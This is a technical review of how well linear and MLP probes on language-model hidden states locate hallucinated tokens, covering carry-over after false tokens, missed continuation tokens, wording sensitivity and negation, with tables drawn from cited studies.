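After a false token, at least four things can raise the scores:

| Cause | Where the extra flags fall | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide labels | True words in the same entity or clause as the error ("a city on the") | They disappear when you retrain the probe on narrower labels |
| Carry-over | True words after the error, even in later sentences ("euro") | They disappear when you correct the error or block attention to it |
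| Passage reliability | The whole passage, including the part before the error | Most of them remain when you correct the error |
| Dependent claims | Later claims that rest on the error ("Thames") | A fact-check shows that these claims are false |

Flags on dependent claims are correct, so a test that counts them as false alarms makes the probe look worse than it is.

Labels that cover whole clauses are the easiest cause to remove. A probe trained on them will tend to flag whole clauses, including the true tokens, and narrowing the labels fixes this.

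Passage reliability is harder to remove because using it lowers the probe's training loss. If answers about obscure court cases contain more errors than answers about famous people, the probe can reduce its loss by giving every token in the court-case answers a slightly higher score. Correcting one date in such an answer hardly changes how reliable the answer is, so most of the extra score should remain.

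### Why a model would carry falsehood forward

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that language models keep track of whether earlier statements were false because this helps them predict the next token. They suggest that in ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that registers that "the moon landing was a hoax" is false can then give a higher probability to "the Earth is flat".

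A test of the idea used artificial texts of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. For example, the tokens could be "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British", with each phrase counted as one token. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random.

Now consider a model that has to predict y′. If it ignores the first statement, the best probability it can give to the correct attribute is

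ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

where A is the number of possible attributes. With ρ = 0.99 and A = 512, that is about 0.99. But if the first statement was false, the second attribute is random too, and the correct one has a probability of only 1/512, or 0.002. Taking the first statement into account therefore improves the predictions. When A is large, the average saving in bits per prediction is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

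This is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and still 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Carry-over follows from this in four steps:

1. To make the saving, the model needs to know whether the first statement was true when it predicts y′.
2. It predicts y′ from the hidden state at x′.
3. So the state at x′ must differ depending on whether the first statement was false, even though "Churchill's nationality" claims nothing.
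4. If the difference is a fixed vector d, a linear probe's score at x′ shifts by w·d before the sigmoid. The shift is zero only if the probe's weights w are at right angles to d.

The first three steps held in the experiments. A network with a single attention layer learned the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. It took about 7,500 batches before a linear classifier at x′ could distinguish true first statements from false ones. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct second attribute after a false first statement.

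Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the signal arises. The attention layer averages contributions from x and y, and training makes them partly cancel when y is the right attribute for x. After a false statement they don't cancel, so the combined vector is longer. The next operation scales all vectors to the same length, so it shrinks the other components more after a false statement than after a true one, and a linear classifier can detect that difference.

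The fourth step is less certain because the researchers trained separate classifiers at y and x′. The two may rely on different directions, so a probe that detects errors at y might not react at x′. Some deeper networks encoded the truth of the first statement at y and then copied it to x′, which makes a shared direction more plausible. Token labels also discourage carry-over, because a true token after an error is labelled 0 and training penalises weights that raise its score. Training a probe only on the last tokens of statements does not impose this penalty.

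It is also unclear how well real text fits the theory. Ravfogel and colleagues counted 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 articles, of which 2.1% were labelled "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as false, so the figures show that denied events cluster, which is weak evidence about false statements. Even if the labels did mark false statements, the effect would be small. If one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is also false is about 4% (0.0009/0.0209), so a probe that flagged the second mention for this reason alone would be wrong about 96% of the time.

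The evidence from a full-sized model is stronger. Llama-3-8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, it gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A vector pointing from the average false state to the average true one was then added to every token's state at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore affects how the model responds to a false context. However, the experiment measured the model's predictions, not a probe's scores. It also doesn't show which tokens carried the trace of the false sentences, because the vector was added to all of them.

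### How far context moves a truth probe

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a hypothesis's probe score changed when a premise was put before it. One dataset was built from school science questions. A premise might be "December is during the winter for New York", and the hypothesis that a certain answer to "In New York, the shortest period of daylight occurs during?" is correct. The other dataset consists of descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. The probes scored each hypothesis once, at the word "correct" or "incorrect" at its end, and a high score meant that the probe judged the hypothesis true.

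The premise effect is the change that a relevant premise makes:

PE = p(hypothesis after premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

The researchers then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise, neither of which should change the score. They divided the size of the resulting change by the size of the premise effect, calling this ratio E1 for random characters and E2 for unrelated premises. Suppose a relevant premise raises the score from 0.50 to 0.78, and an unrelated one moves it by 0.25 in either direction. Then E2 is 0.25/0.28, or about 0.9. The ideal value is 0, and a value of 1 means that the replacement moves the score as much as a relevant premise does.

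The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Probe and dataset | E1 / E2, trained without premises | E1 / E2, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, science questions | 1.04 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Mean difference, science questions | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| Logistic regression, picture descriptions | 0.99 / 1.11 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
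| Mean difference, picture descriptions | 0.99 / 1.10 | 0.53 / 0.73 |

For most of the probes trained without premises, an irrelevant premise shifted the score about as much as a relevant one. Training with premises lowered every ratio (E2), but this doesn't show that the probes learned to ignore irrelevant text, because they also reacted more strongly to relevant premises, which makes the denominator larger. Multiplying E2 by the average premise effect roughly gives the absolute shift. For logistic regression on the science questions, an irrelevant premise moved the score by about 0.24 whether or not the probe was trained with premises. On the picture descriptions, training with premises increased the shift from about 0.20 to 0.29.

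Choosing a different layer doesn't seem to help. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both better than chance and insensitive to premises.

These results show that almost any preceding text can move a truth score. They don't show that false text makes true tokens score as more false, because the unrelated premises weren't chosen to be false. Another of their experiments, on Llama-2-13B, comes closer. They left the words of the premise unchanged but shifted its hidden states along the probe's direction, from true towards false. Hypotheses that followed from the premise then scored lower, by around ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that contradicted it scored higher. So how false one statement looks internally can affect the score of the next. This is sound reasoning when the statements are related, but it would be carry-over if the second had nothing to do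 with the first.

### When the later claims are false too

Some flags after an error are correct because the model has made more errors. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how far later errors depend on the first one. They put 200 hard factual questions to three chat models and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built at least one claim on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model regenerate the rest of the answer. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false or unsupported later claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75.

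A control experiment complicates the inference that the later errors came from the first. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, the improvement was about the same (p = 0.38). They leave two explanations open. Any replacement may break up a chain of claims that elaborated on the original fact, or the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new opening happened to make less likely. The selection of answers may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only answers where a claim built on the error, so almost any rewrite was likely to look better.

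Whether the later claims are false matters more for judging a probe than why they are false. Over nine in ten of the original answers contained at least one more error, so many flags after the first would have been right. That share is high partly because of the selection and partly because the models almost never knew the answers to the questions. On easier topics, more of the later flags would be false alarms.

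A model can also repeat a falsehood from earlier in the text, in which case flagging the second mention is as correct as flagging the first. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a false fact, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among true statements and then asked about it. All the attention-based models except the smallest repeated the error at least 93% of the time in the longer texts, even for facts they otherwise knew. The worked examples in the prompt instructed them to answer only from the text, so the rate would probably be lower in free writing.

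Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern in long answers. When their system detected a hallucination, it inserted a correction or retraction into the text before the model continued. The effect on later text reduced hallucinations by 35%. Prasad and colleagues attribute this partly to the model avoiding claims that would have built on the error, but the corrections may also have made the model more cautious in general. Answers with corrections contained about 59 checkable entities on average, compared with 64 in the original model's answers.

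### False alarms that the usual scores leave out

The most common way of testing token-level probes can miss false alarms altogether. By the end of training, the loss used by Obeso and colleagues has no term for background tokens, so nothing keeps those tokens' scores low while the probe's weights keep changing. Their AUC for long answers leaves out the same tokens. If a probe also gave every full stop a score of 0.99, a reader would see a highlight at the end of every sentence, but the probe's AUC and its recall at 10% false alarms would stay the same because full stops lie outside the entities.

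Obeso and colleagues report one score that covers background tokens. Solutions to maths problems have no entities to annotate, so they gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.86 and caught 69% of the wrong solutions while flagging 10% of the correct ones. The other 90% of correct solutions had no flagged tokens, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't flag tokens at random in text without errors. But the result doesn't show whether the probe flags true tokens beside an error, because only the highest score counts, and extra flags on correct steps in a wrong solution can only improve the probe's measured performance.

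Their test of stopping a model mid-answer has a similar limit. The system halts at the first token above the threshold, so the test penalises false alarms before an error but cannot measure carry-over, because the model never writes the text where it would appear.

Carry-over onto true entities does lower the entity AUC, but the average hides it. Suppose a third of the supported entities come right after a hallucinated one. An overall false-alarm rate of 10% per entity could then mean 5% after a supported entity and 20% after a hallucinated one:

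(2/3) × 5% + (1/3) × 20% = 10%

Splitting the supported entities this way would need no new labels. But a difference between the groups would not prove carry-over, because errors cluster in difficult passages, where the passage's low reliability also raises the scores.

### A test that isolates carry-over

To separate these causes, you can put the same true sentence after a true statement and after a false one:

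- "The capital of France is Paris. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level."
- "The capital of France is London. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level."

The second sentence is true in both versions, with the same tokens and labels. It also has nothing to do with France, so changing the first sentence should not change whether the model represents it as true. "The country's currency is the euro" would be a worse choice, because "London" might suggest the pound.

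For a linear probe, the constant b cancels out when you compare the scores before the sigmoid. The carry-over at a token is then

Δ = w·(h after the false statement − h after the true statement)

Measuring Δ avoids the sigmoid's distortion, which compresses differences between scores near 0 or 1. A token with a score of 0.05 rises to 0.28 if Δ is 2 and to 0.51 if Δ is 3. A shift that leaves one token below the threshold can push another over it.

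The test needs many pairs because Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text also changes scores. The average Δ should be clearly above zero. The test should also include first sentences that are true but surprising, in case the probe reacts to unlikely words rather than false ones.

A positive Δ could still come from passage reliability, because one false sentence is also evidence that the passage is unreliable. Two variations can help separate the causes. The first adds true sentences between the error and the test sentence. A trace of the error itself should fade with distance, while a judgement about the whole passage may persist. The second begins the text with a sentence such as "This page is from a satirical website", which makes the passage less reliable without adding a factual error. If the score rises as much as it does after "London", the probe is probably responding to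 the reliability of the passage.

Blocking the test sentence's attention to "London" alone can confirm the route. Any part of Δ that remains must have come through other tokens, such as the full stop. Blocking its attention to the whole first sentence would be uninformative, because Δ must then be zero.

### Finding the claim before judging it

Prasad and colleagues partly address this problem by using one probe to locate entities and another to score them. The first probe, a small four-layer transformer, takes the hidden states after layer 20 of Gemma-3-12B and predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. These predictions divide the text into entities and background. The second probe pools the hidden states from layers 20 and 30 across an entity's tokens and gives the whole entity a single probability of being hallucinated.

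On held-out answers, the two probes reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.88. According to the text, the judging probe scored 0.94, but the accompanying plots leave it unclear which figure belongs to which probe. Either way, the judging probe's AUC was calculated using entity boundaries that the annotating model had drawn. When the two probes ran in sequence on new answers, with corrections inserted, 85% of the flagged entities were hallucinated and the system caught 56% of the hallucinations. Without the corrections, these figures were 88% and 61%.

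The judging probe scores only what the first probe marks as an entity, so a full stop or a "the" between entities can't get a high score. False alarms on background words, which the entity AUC leaves out, can therefore arise only if the first probe mistakes background for an entity. The design also removes a conflict in the training labels. The judging probe learns from the whole of "born in 2002", so "born" no longer needs its own truth label.

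True words inside a false entity are flagged too, because the whole entity gets a single verdict. If the first probe draws the entity's boundaries too wide, the false alarm covers a whole clause. The verdict is also available only once the entity is complete.

Carry-over from an earlier false token may also cause true tokens to be flagged. The probe judges each entity only from that entity's tokens, but their hidden states already contain information from the earlier text. If "London" leaves a trace in the state at "euro", treating "euro" as a separate entity doesn't remove it. Inserting a correction after "London" might weaken the trace, but the share of flags that were right was no higher with corrections than without. This doesn't rule out carry-over, because corrections also make hallucinations rarer, so the same rate of false alarms makes up a larger share of the flags.

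## False tokens that the probe misses

Probes rarely flag every token in a false span, partly because of how they are trained. The span-max loss does not penalise a probe for flagging only one token of a five-token name, and in the 2025 experiment on Qwen, the annotating model labelled the parts of multi-token names inconsistently. The later tokens of a wrong name are also harder to recognise as false, because they are easy to predict once the name has begun.

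### One wrong name, token by token

Suppose Clara Osei designed a lighthouse, and a model writes "The lighthouse's architect was Henrik Vandermolen". The names and the probabilities in the table are invented. A token's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so improbable tokens have high surprisal.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | What the token adds |
|---|---|---|---|
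| "Hen" | 0.04 | 4.6 | a guess at the architect |
| "rik" | 0.90 | 0.2 | the rest of a common first name |
| "Vand" | 0.20 | 2.3 | a guess at the surname |
| "erm" | 0.85 | 0.2 | more of the surname |
| "olen" | 0.98 | 0.03 | the end of the surname |

A detector that flags everything above 2 bits marks "Hen" and "Vand" and misses the other three tokens. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because "rik" would be just as predictable if the architect really were called Henrik. Its probability reflects how names beginning with "Hen" usually continue, and has little to do with the lighthouse.

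In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. Its wrong answer began with "Spanish". Only that first token had a low probability, and the rest were so probable that the answer as a whole looked reliable.

Their remedy is to carry the doubt forward. If r is the chance that the previous token is right, the chance that the current one is right is

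a·r + g·(1 − r)

Here a is the probability the model gives the current token, computed as if the earlier text were correct, and g is the chance that the token is right although the previous one was wrong. A small regression model estimates g from the two tokens' probabilities and the attention between them. In the lighthouse example, suppose r is 0.04 at "Hen" and g is 0, since "rik" can't be right if "Hen" is wrong. The estimate for "rik" then drops from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.04, or 0.036. Vazhentsev and colleagues used the method to decide whether to reject whole outputs, so their results don't show how well the corrected scores locate errors.

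### The first false token and the ones after it

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this drop on real errors. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions that language models wrote from source texts. Human annotators marked the spans that the source does not support. Snel and Oh reproduced the output probabilities of Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2-chat for each model's own responses. They grouped the false tokens by position within the span and measured how well the model's uncertainty separated each group from the true tokens. Each model had between about 1,400 and 1,950 false spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

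Entropy and perplexity reached an AUC of nearly 0.8 for onset tokens in all four models, but every signal had an AUC only slightly above 0.5 for continuation tokens. Snel and Oh found the same pattern when they analysed responses one at a time, although the AUC for onset tokens varied widely between responses.

The 0.8 may overstate how well false tokens can be told apart from true ones. The true tokens in the comparison include commas, articles and the later parts of true names, which are easy to predict. False spans tend to begin at the start of a new name or number, where the first token can be uncertain even if the name is true. Snel and Oh sorted true text by its position in the response, not by whether a name was starting. When Obeso and colleagues compared false entities only with true entities, entropy had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, although the texts and models were different.

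Snel and Oh measured only output uncertainty and left hidden states to future work. They suggested that hidden states might show an even stronger contrast between positions, but the contrast could also be weaker. The hidden state at "rik" depends on "Hen" and on the question about the lighthouse, so it could still hold information that the name is wrong, even though "rik" was easy to predict.

On SmolLM2's text, continuation tokens were also harder to detect from hidden states than onsets were. Gupta and Buscaldi's plain MLP classifier had an AUC of 0.90 for onsets and 0.72, still well above chance, for continuation tokens, each measured against all other tokens.

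The F1 scores are in the opposite order, because continuation tokens are so much more common. A useful comparison is the F1 of a detector that gives every token the label in question, which can be worked out from the token counts:

| Text written by | Onset F1: MLP | Onset F1: label everything | Continuation F1: MLP | Continuation F1: label everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
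| TinyLlama | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The 0.80 for TinyLlama is less impressive than it looks because 57% of the tokens in that test were continuation tokens. The result for Mistral-7B, where such tokens were rare, is the clearest evidence that hidden states carry a signal beyond the onset.

A less encouraging result comes from *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. Linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, with all false tokens counted together. Training a probe on each of Llama's 32 layers separately didn't help. A low combined figure can hide a good onset signal, because the combined AUC is an average weighted by the number of tokens. RAGTruth's false spans have a mean length of 9.4, so about 11% of false tokens are onsets. With an AUC of 0.8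 for onsets and 0.52 for the rest, the combined AUC is

0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.52 ≈ 0.55

The probes may have worked at onsets and failed elsewhere, or they may have been weak everywhere. The combined figure is consistent with both. It is also unclear why Gupta and Buscaldi had more success with continuation tokens.

### Why the last token can be the best one

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) first reported that truth signals peak at particular tokens, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four models give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They trained separate probes for different positions and layers, but every probe learned from one label per answer.

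The best position was usually in the exact answer tokens, the ones that would alter whether the answer is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, sentences with an ambiguous-looking pronoun, and maths problems.

| Token that the probe reads | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
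|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The last answer token gave better results than the first. Snel and Oh found the strongest signal at the first false token, but they measured uncertainty, which is greatest at the start, where the model could still write many different names. A probe that judges whether an answer is correct needs a hidden state that contains the whole answer. If the architect had been Henrik Osei, the correct and the wrong answer would both begin with "Henrik", and no probe could tell them apart until the surname.

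The two studies also used different comparison groups. Orgad and colleagues compared the last tokens of wrong answers with those of correct ones. Snel and Oh compared onset tokens with true tokens of every kind, which favours positions where a name begins.

Orgad and colleagues measured output probabilities, and their results fit Snel and Oh's well. For Mistral-7B on the trivia questions, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens had an AUC of 0.85, as good as the probe on the last answer token. The average probability had an AUC of 0.78, and the highest had only 0.55, barely better than chance. Most of the signal therefore came from the least probable token.

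Each of these probes was trained for its own position, so it doesn't follow that a single token-level probe would score highest at the end of a false name. The token just after the answer also did about as well as the last answer token, so the signal extends past the answer. To find the answer tokens, Orgad and colleagues used the known correct answer or a second language model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) considers this impractical in real use and instead reads the last token of the first sentence, which is simpler but no longer identifies the wrong words.

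### Errors with no uncertain token

If a model is confident in a wrong name, even the first token may have a high probability, so a detector based on uncertainty can miss the whole span. A probe on the hidden states might still detect the error, but a result from Orgad and colleagues suggests that this is harder than detecting a guess. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by how the answers varied, and tested whether probes could recognise each type. Across four models, the AUCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These figures are not detection rates for false answers, because each probe had to separate one type of question from all the others, including other kinds of error.

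Earlier text can also make a model more confident. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B either a correct or a wrong answer to the first step of two-step questions. They then measured the probability of the model's answer to the second step, both after this reasoning and after a direct question with the first answer already filled in. The same second answer was more probable after the reasoning in 63.7% of 1,042 cases. On average, its probability per token was about 1.35 times as high. Whether the first answer was right made no reliable difference.

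A fixed threshold on uncertainty will therefore miss some errors because of the text before them. Zhang and colleagues instead rank each token's uncertainty against that of the tokens just before it, which helps an onset stand out in an otherwise confident passage. This doesn't help with continuation tokens such as "rik", which ranks low because it comes right after "Hen". The method improved the detection of wrong final answers in about three quarters of 65 settings, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it locates false tokens.

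### Errors early and late in a chain of reasoning

How many errors a probe misses can also depend on how far into the text they come. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each sentence counts as one step, and Claude labelled the steps as false or not. The probe gives each step a single score, based on a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The results are therefore about sentences, not single tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were:

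| Measure | First third of the chain | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | about 0.89 | about 0.82 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | about 0.89 | about 0.74 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.34 | over 0.80 |
| Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | about 0.74 | about 0.74 |

The researchers conclude that early errors give only sparse and weak evidence, while later steps accumulate stronger signals. The recall supports this, but the AUC is evidence against it, because a false step was more likely to outscore a true one early in the chain than late. Both results make sense if early scores are lower overall. For example, if early false steps score around 0.4 and early true ones around 0.1, the probe ranks them almost perfectly but flags none of the false steps at a threshold of 0.5.

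The other figures suggest that something like this happened. Accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 14% of early steps and 55% of late ones were false, and that the false-alarm rate (the share of true steps the probe flagged) rose from about 2% to about 33%. The early estimates are rough, because the reported F1 of below 0.35 is too low for a precision of 0.74 and a recall of at least 0.31. But even if the early precision was only 0.4, the early false-alarm rate was still around 5%. So the probe gave higher scores to both true and false steps late in the chain.

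Early errors score low, but they are easier to tell from true steps than late errors are, and a lower threshold for early steps would catch more of them. The researchers attribute the low recall partly to the rarity of early errors. Some of the high AUC for early steps may come from easy true steps, such as sentences that restate the question.

### Reading neighbouring tokens together

If "Hen" and "Vand" are false, "rik" between them almost certainly belongs to the same error. A detector can use this to fill the gaps in a span. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* shows how strong the pattern is in RAGTruth, where it labels whole words:

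- After a true word, the next word is false with a probability of 0.006.
- After a false word, the next word is false with a probability of 0.902.

If a word has a false word on either side, and we ignore everything else about it, the probability that it is false is more than 99.9%. The weight for its being false is 0.902 × 0.902, or about 0.81. The weight for its being true is only 0.098 × 0.006, or about 0.0006, because the text would have to leave the false span and immediately enter another.

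The probability of 0.902 partly reflects how the annotators drew the spans. If they had marked only the fewest words that need changing to correct each error, the spans would be shorter and the probability lower. A detector that learns to fill gaps from RAGTruth therefore also learns RAGTruth's convention for drawing spans.

The researcher trained a BiGRU, a small recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, to make use of the neighbouring words. Its 33 features per word included overlap with the source, a separate model's judgement of whether the source supports the sentence, and the word's surprisal under TinyLlama. All 33 features are external to the model that wrote the text, so this detector is not a probe. Logistic regression on each word's features reached an AUC of 0.730, and the BiGRU reached 0.840.

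Only part of this gain comes from the neighbouring words. An MLP of about the same size, which still scored each word alone, reached 0.765. A BiGRU trained and tested on words in random order reached 0.791, so the correct order added the remaining 4.9 points. A version that processes words only in the forward direction, as a monitor must while the model is still generating text, reached 0.802.

The same kind of network also raised the AUC for hidden states, from 0.54 to 0.64 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.57 to 0.63 for Mistral-7B. Neighbouring hidden states evidently contain some extra information, but these scores are still too low for a useful monitor.

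### Do filled gaps blur the boundaries?

Suppose that both the name and the city are wrong in "The architect was Henrik Vandermolen, who came from Oslo". A detector that fills gaps between flagged tokens will tend to flag "who came from" as well. That is correct if the labelling convention marks whole clauses, but a false alarm if it marks only whole entities.

Some evidence suggests that the BiGRU blurs the start of false spans. On average, its score was already about 0.50 just before a false span began and rose only to 0.62 by the span's fifteenth word. A reader would see a gradual brightening instead of a clear edge. The backward reading probably contributes, because it has already passed through the false span when it reaches the true words before it. The forward-only version started lower, at 0.42, and rose more steeply.

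The researcher also counted how often each detector placed an onset within three words of the true one:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each word alone | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network, nearby words | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| BiGRU, whole text | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The BiGRU found far fewer onsets than logistic regression, but the onsets it marked were more often right. The convolutional network, which uses only a short stretch of text around each word, kept logistic regression's higher recall and improved the precision too. Its overall AUC was 0.813, so it gained most of the benefit of reading neighbouring words without losing onsets.

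The BiGRU also had an F1 of only 0.39 for whole spans, compared with 0.59 for LettuceDetect, a much larger language model fine-tuned to label tokens. The researcher attributes this gap to the BiGRU being smaller and trained to rank well. The gap is weaker evidence of blurring than the onset results, because the two systems differ in many ways.

The closest evidence for hidden states comes from Gupta and Buscaldi, who added a layer that learns which labels tend to follow each other and so discourages a continuation label with no onset before it. On SmolLM2's text, this raised precision for onsets from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. Recall for continuation tokens also fell, from 0.53 to 0.35, as would be expected if missing an onset now often causes the probe to miss the rest of the span. Continuation recall fell much less on text from the other two models.

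## Sensitivity to wording

A probe is sensitive to wording if its score changes when the same claim is written differently, such as with a synonym, a new word order or a typo, or in another language.

Negation is a separate problem, although researchers often test it alongside the others. Adding "not" to "The capital of France is London" makes the sentence true, so the probe's score should change, but it may not.

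AUC can hide a wording effect. Suppose a probe scores "London" at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 in three wordings, and "Paris" at 0.04, 0.12 and 0.02 in the same three. Every "London" score is higher than every "Paris" score, so the AUC is 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses the error in the third wording. Most of the evidence below consists of AUCs or accuracies for whole statements, which show a shift in scores only when it is large enough to change a ranking or a classification.

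### An early probe and a basketball player

One of the first truth probes comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It is a small MLP that reads the last token of a statement, and a high score means true. They collected 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and inventions. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. They concluded that these models represent whether a statement is true, whatever its topic.

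They also scored a few extra statements with the OPT probe, including four about the basketball player Kevin Durant. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Statement | Truth | Score | Before the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" | true | 0.988 | 4.4 |
| "Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player" | true | 0.711 | 0.9 |
| "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" | true | 0.047 | −3.0 |
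| "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" | false | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

Using "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player, moved the probe's score more than half as far as the false "baseball player" did, and reversed the classification. The typo also moved the score, but not past 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell argued that the probe is more stable than the probability the model assigns to a sentence, which the typo made nearly 200 billion times smaller.

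They suspect that the model hadn't learned the word "basketeer". If so, the low score may come from the model rather than the probe, because the hidden state had no sign of a true claim to detect. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies question paraphrases that lead a model to a wrong answer. On average, these were only slightly longer and somewhat more complex than paraphrases that left the answer correct. Blaming a probe for a changed score therefore requires checking whether the model still gets the fact right in the new wording.

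### How a probe comes to mix truth with wording

A probe can also be at fault when the model represents the claim perfectly well. Imagine a hidden state with only two numbers. The first, f, is 1 for a false claim and −1 for a true one. The second, u, is 1 for unusual wording and −1 for ordinary wording. In the training data, every false statement happens to be worded unusually and every true one ordinarily, so f and u are always equal. The probe computes

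z = w₁·f + w₂·u

and puts z through the sigmoid. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all give z = 3 for the false statements and z = −3 for the true ones, so the labels can't decide between them. The L2 penalty can. It grows with w₁² + w₂², which is 9 for the first two choices and 4.5 for the third, so training prefers the even mixture. The mixture works on the training data and fails when wording and truth come apart:

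| Claim | Wording | f | u | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | ordinary (as in training) | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| false | unusual (as in training) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| true | unusual | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| true | very unusual | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| false | very ordinary | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Wording alone caused the false alarm in the fourth row and the miss in the fifth. Training on examples that break the link between wording and falsehood, such as false statements in ordinary words, fixes this by pushing w₂ towards 0. But you have to know what the link is to choose those examples, and it can be hard to find in a real hidden state, where it could involve any of thousands of numbers.

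*Structured but Silent* (2026) measured this kind of mixing in probes for another property, which capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes were right on 94% of ordinary requests to Llama-3.1-8B and on 60% of 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On the same two sets, the accuracy of a classifier that only counts words fell from 83% to 39%. The probes had therefore learned something beyond the words, but they also relied on the words.

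### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) were the first to seriously challenge Azaria and Mitchell's conclusion, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the probe at three layers near the end of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true.

| Test statements | Accuracy, no negation in training | Accuracy, some negation in training |
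|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, plain | 81–83% | |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies, plain | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so it would be right on the negated version only when it was wrong on the plain one, which is 17–19% of the time. The measured accuracy of 37–41% is between that and the roughly 80% expected of a probe that handled negation properly. The training data for the last column included the plain versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements on the other topic, which improved accuracy only a little.

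Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a property that merely coincides with truth in the training data. They suggested that this property could be, for example, "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". They also trained a probe without truth labels, by having it give opposite scores to a statement and its negation. At the last layer, that probe detected the word "not" rather than truth, averaging 0.97 on plain statements and 0.04 on negated ones, whether or not they were true.

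The two-number example shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. Replace u with a number a that equals f in plain statements and −f in negated ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) suggests that early layers hold a feature of this sort, something like how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in "Paris is in France", which is true, and just as closely in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained on plain statements again settles on 1.5 for each weight, so for a negated statement

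z = 1.5·f − 1.5·f = 0

and the probe is guessing. If a varies more strongly than f, the penalty favours a, and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

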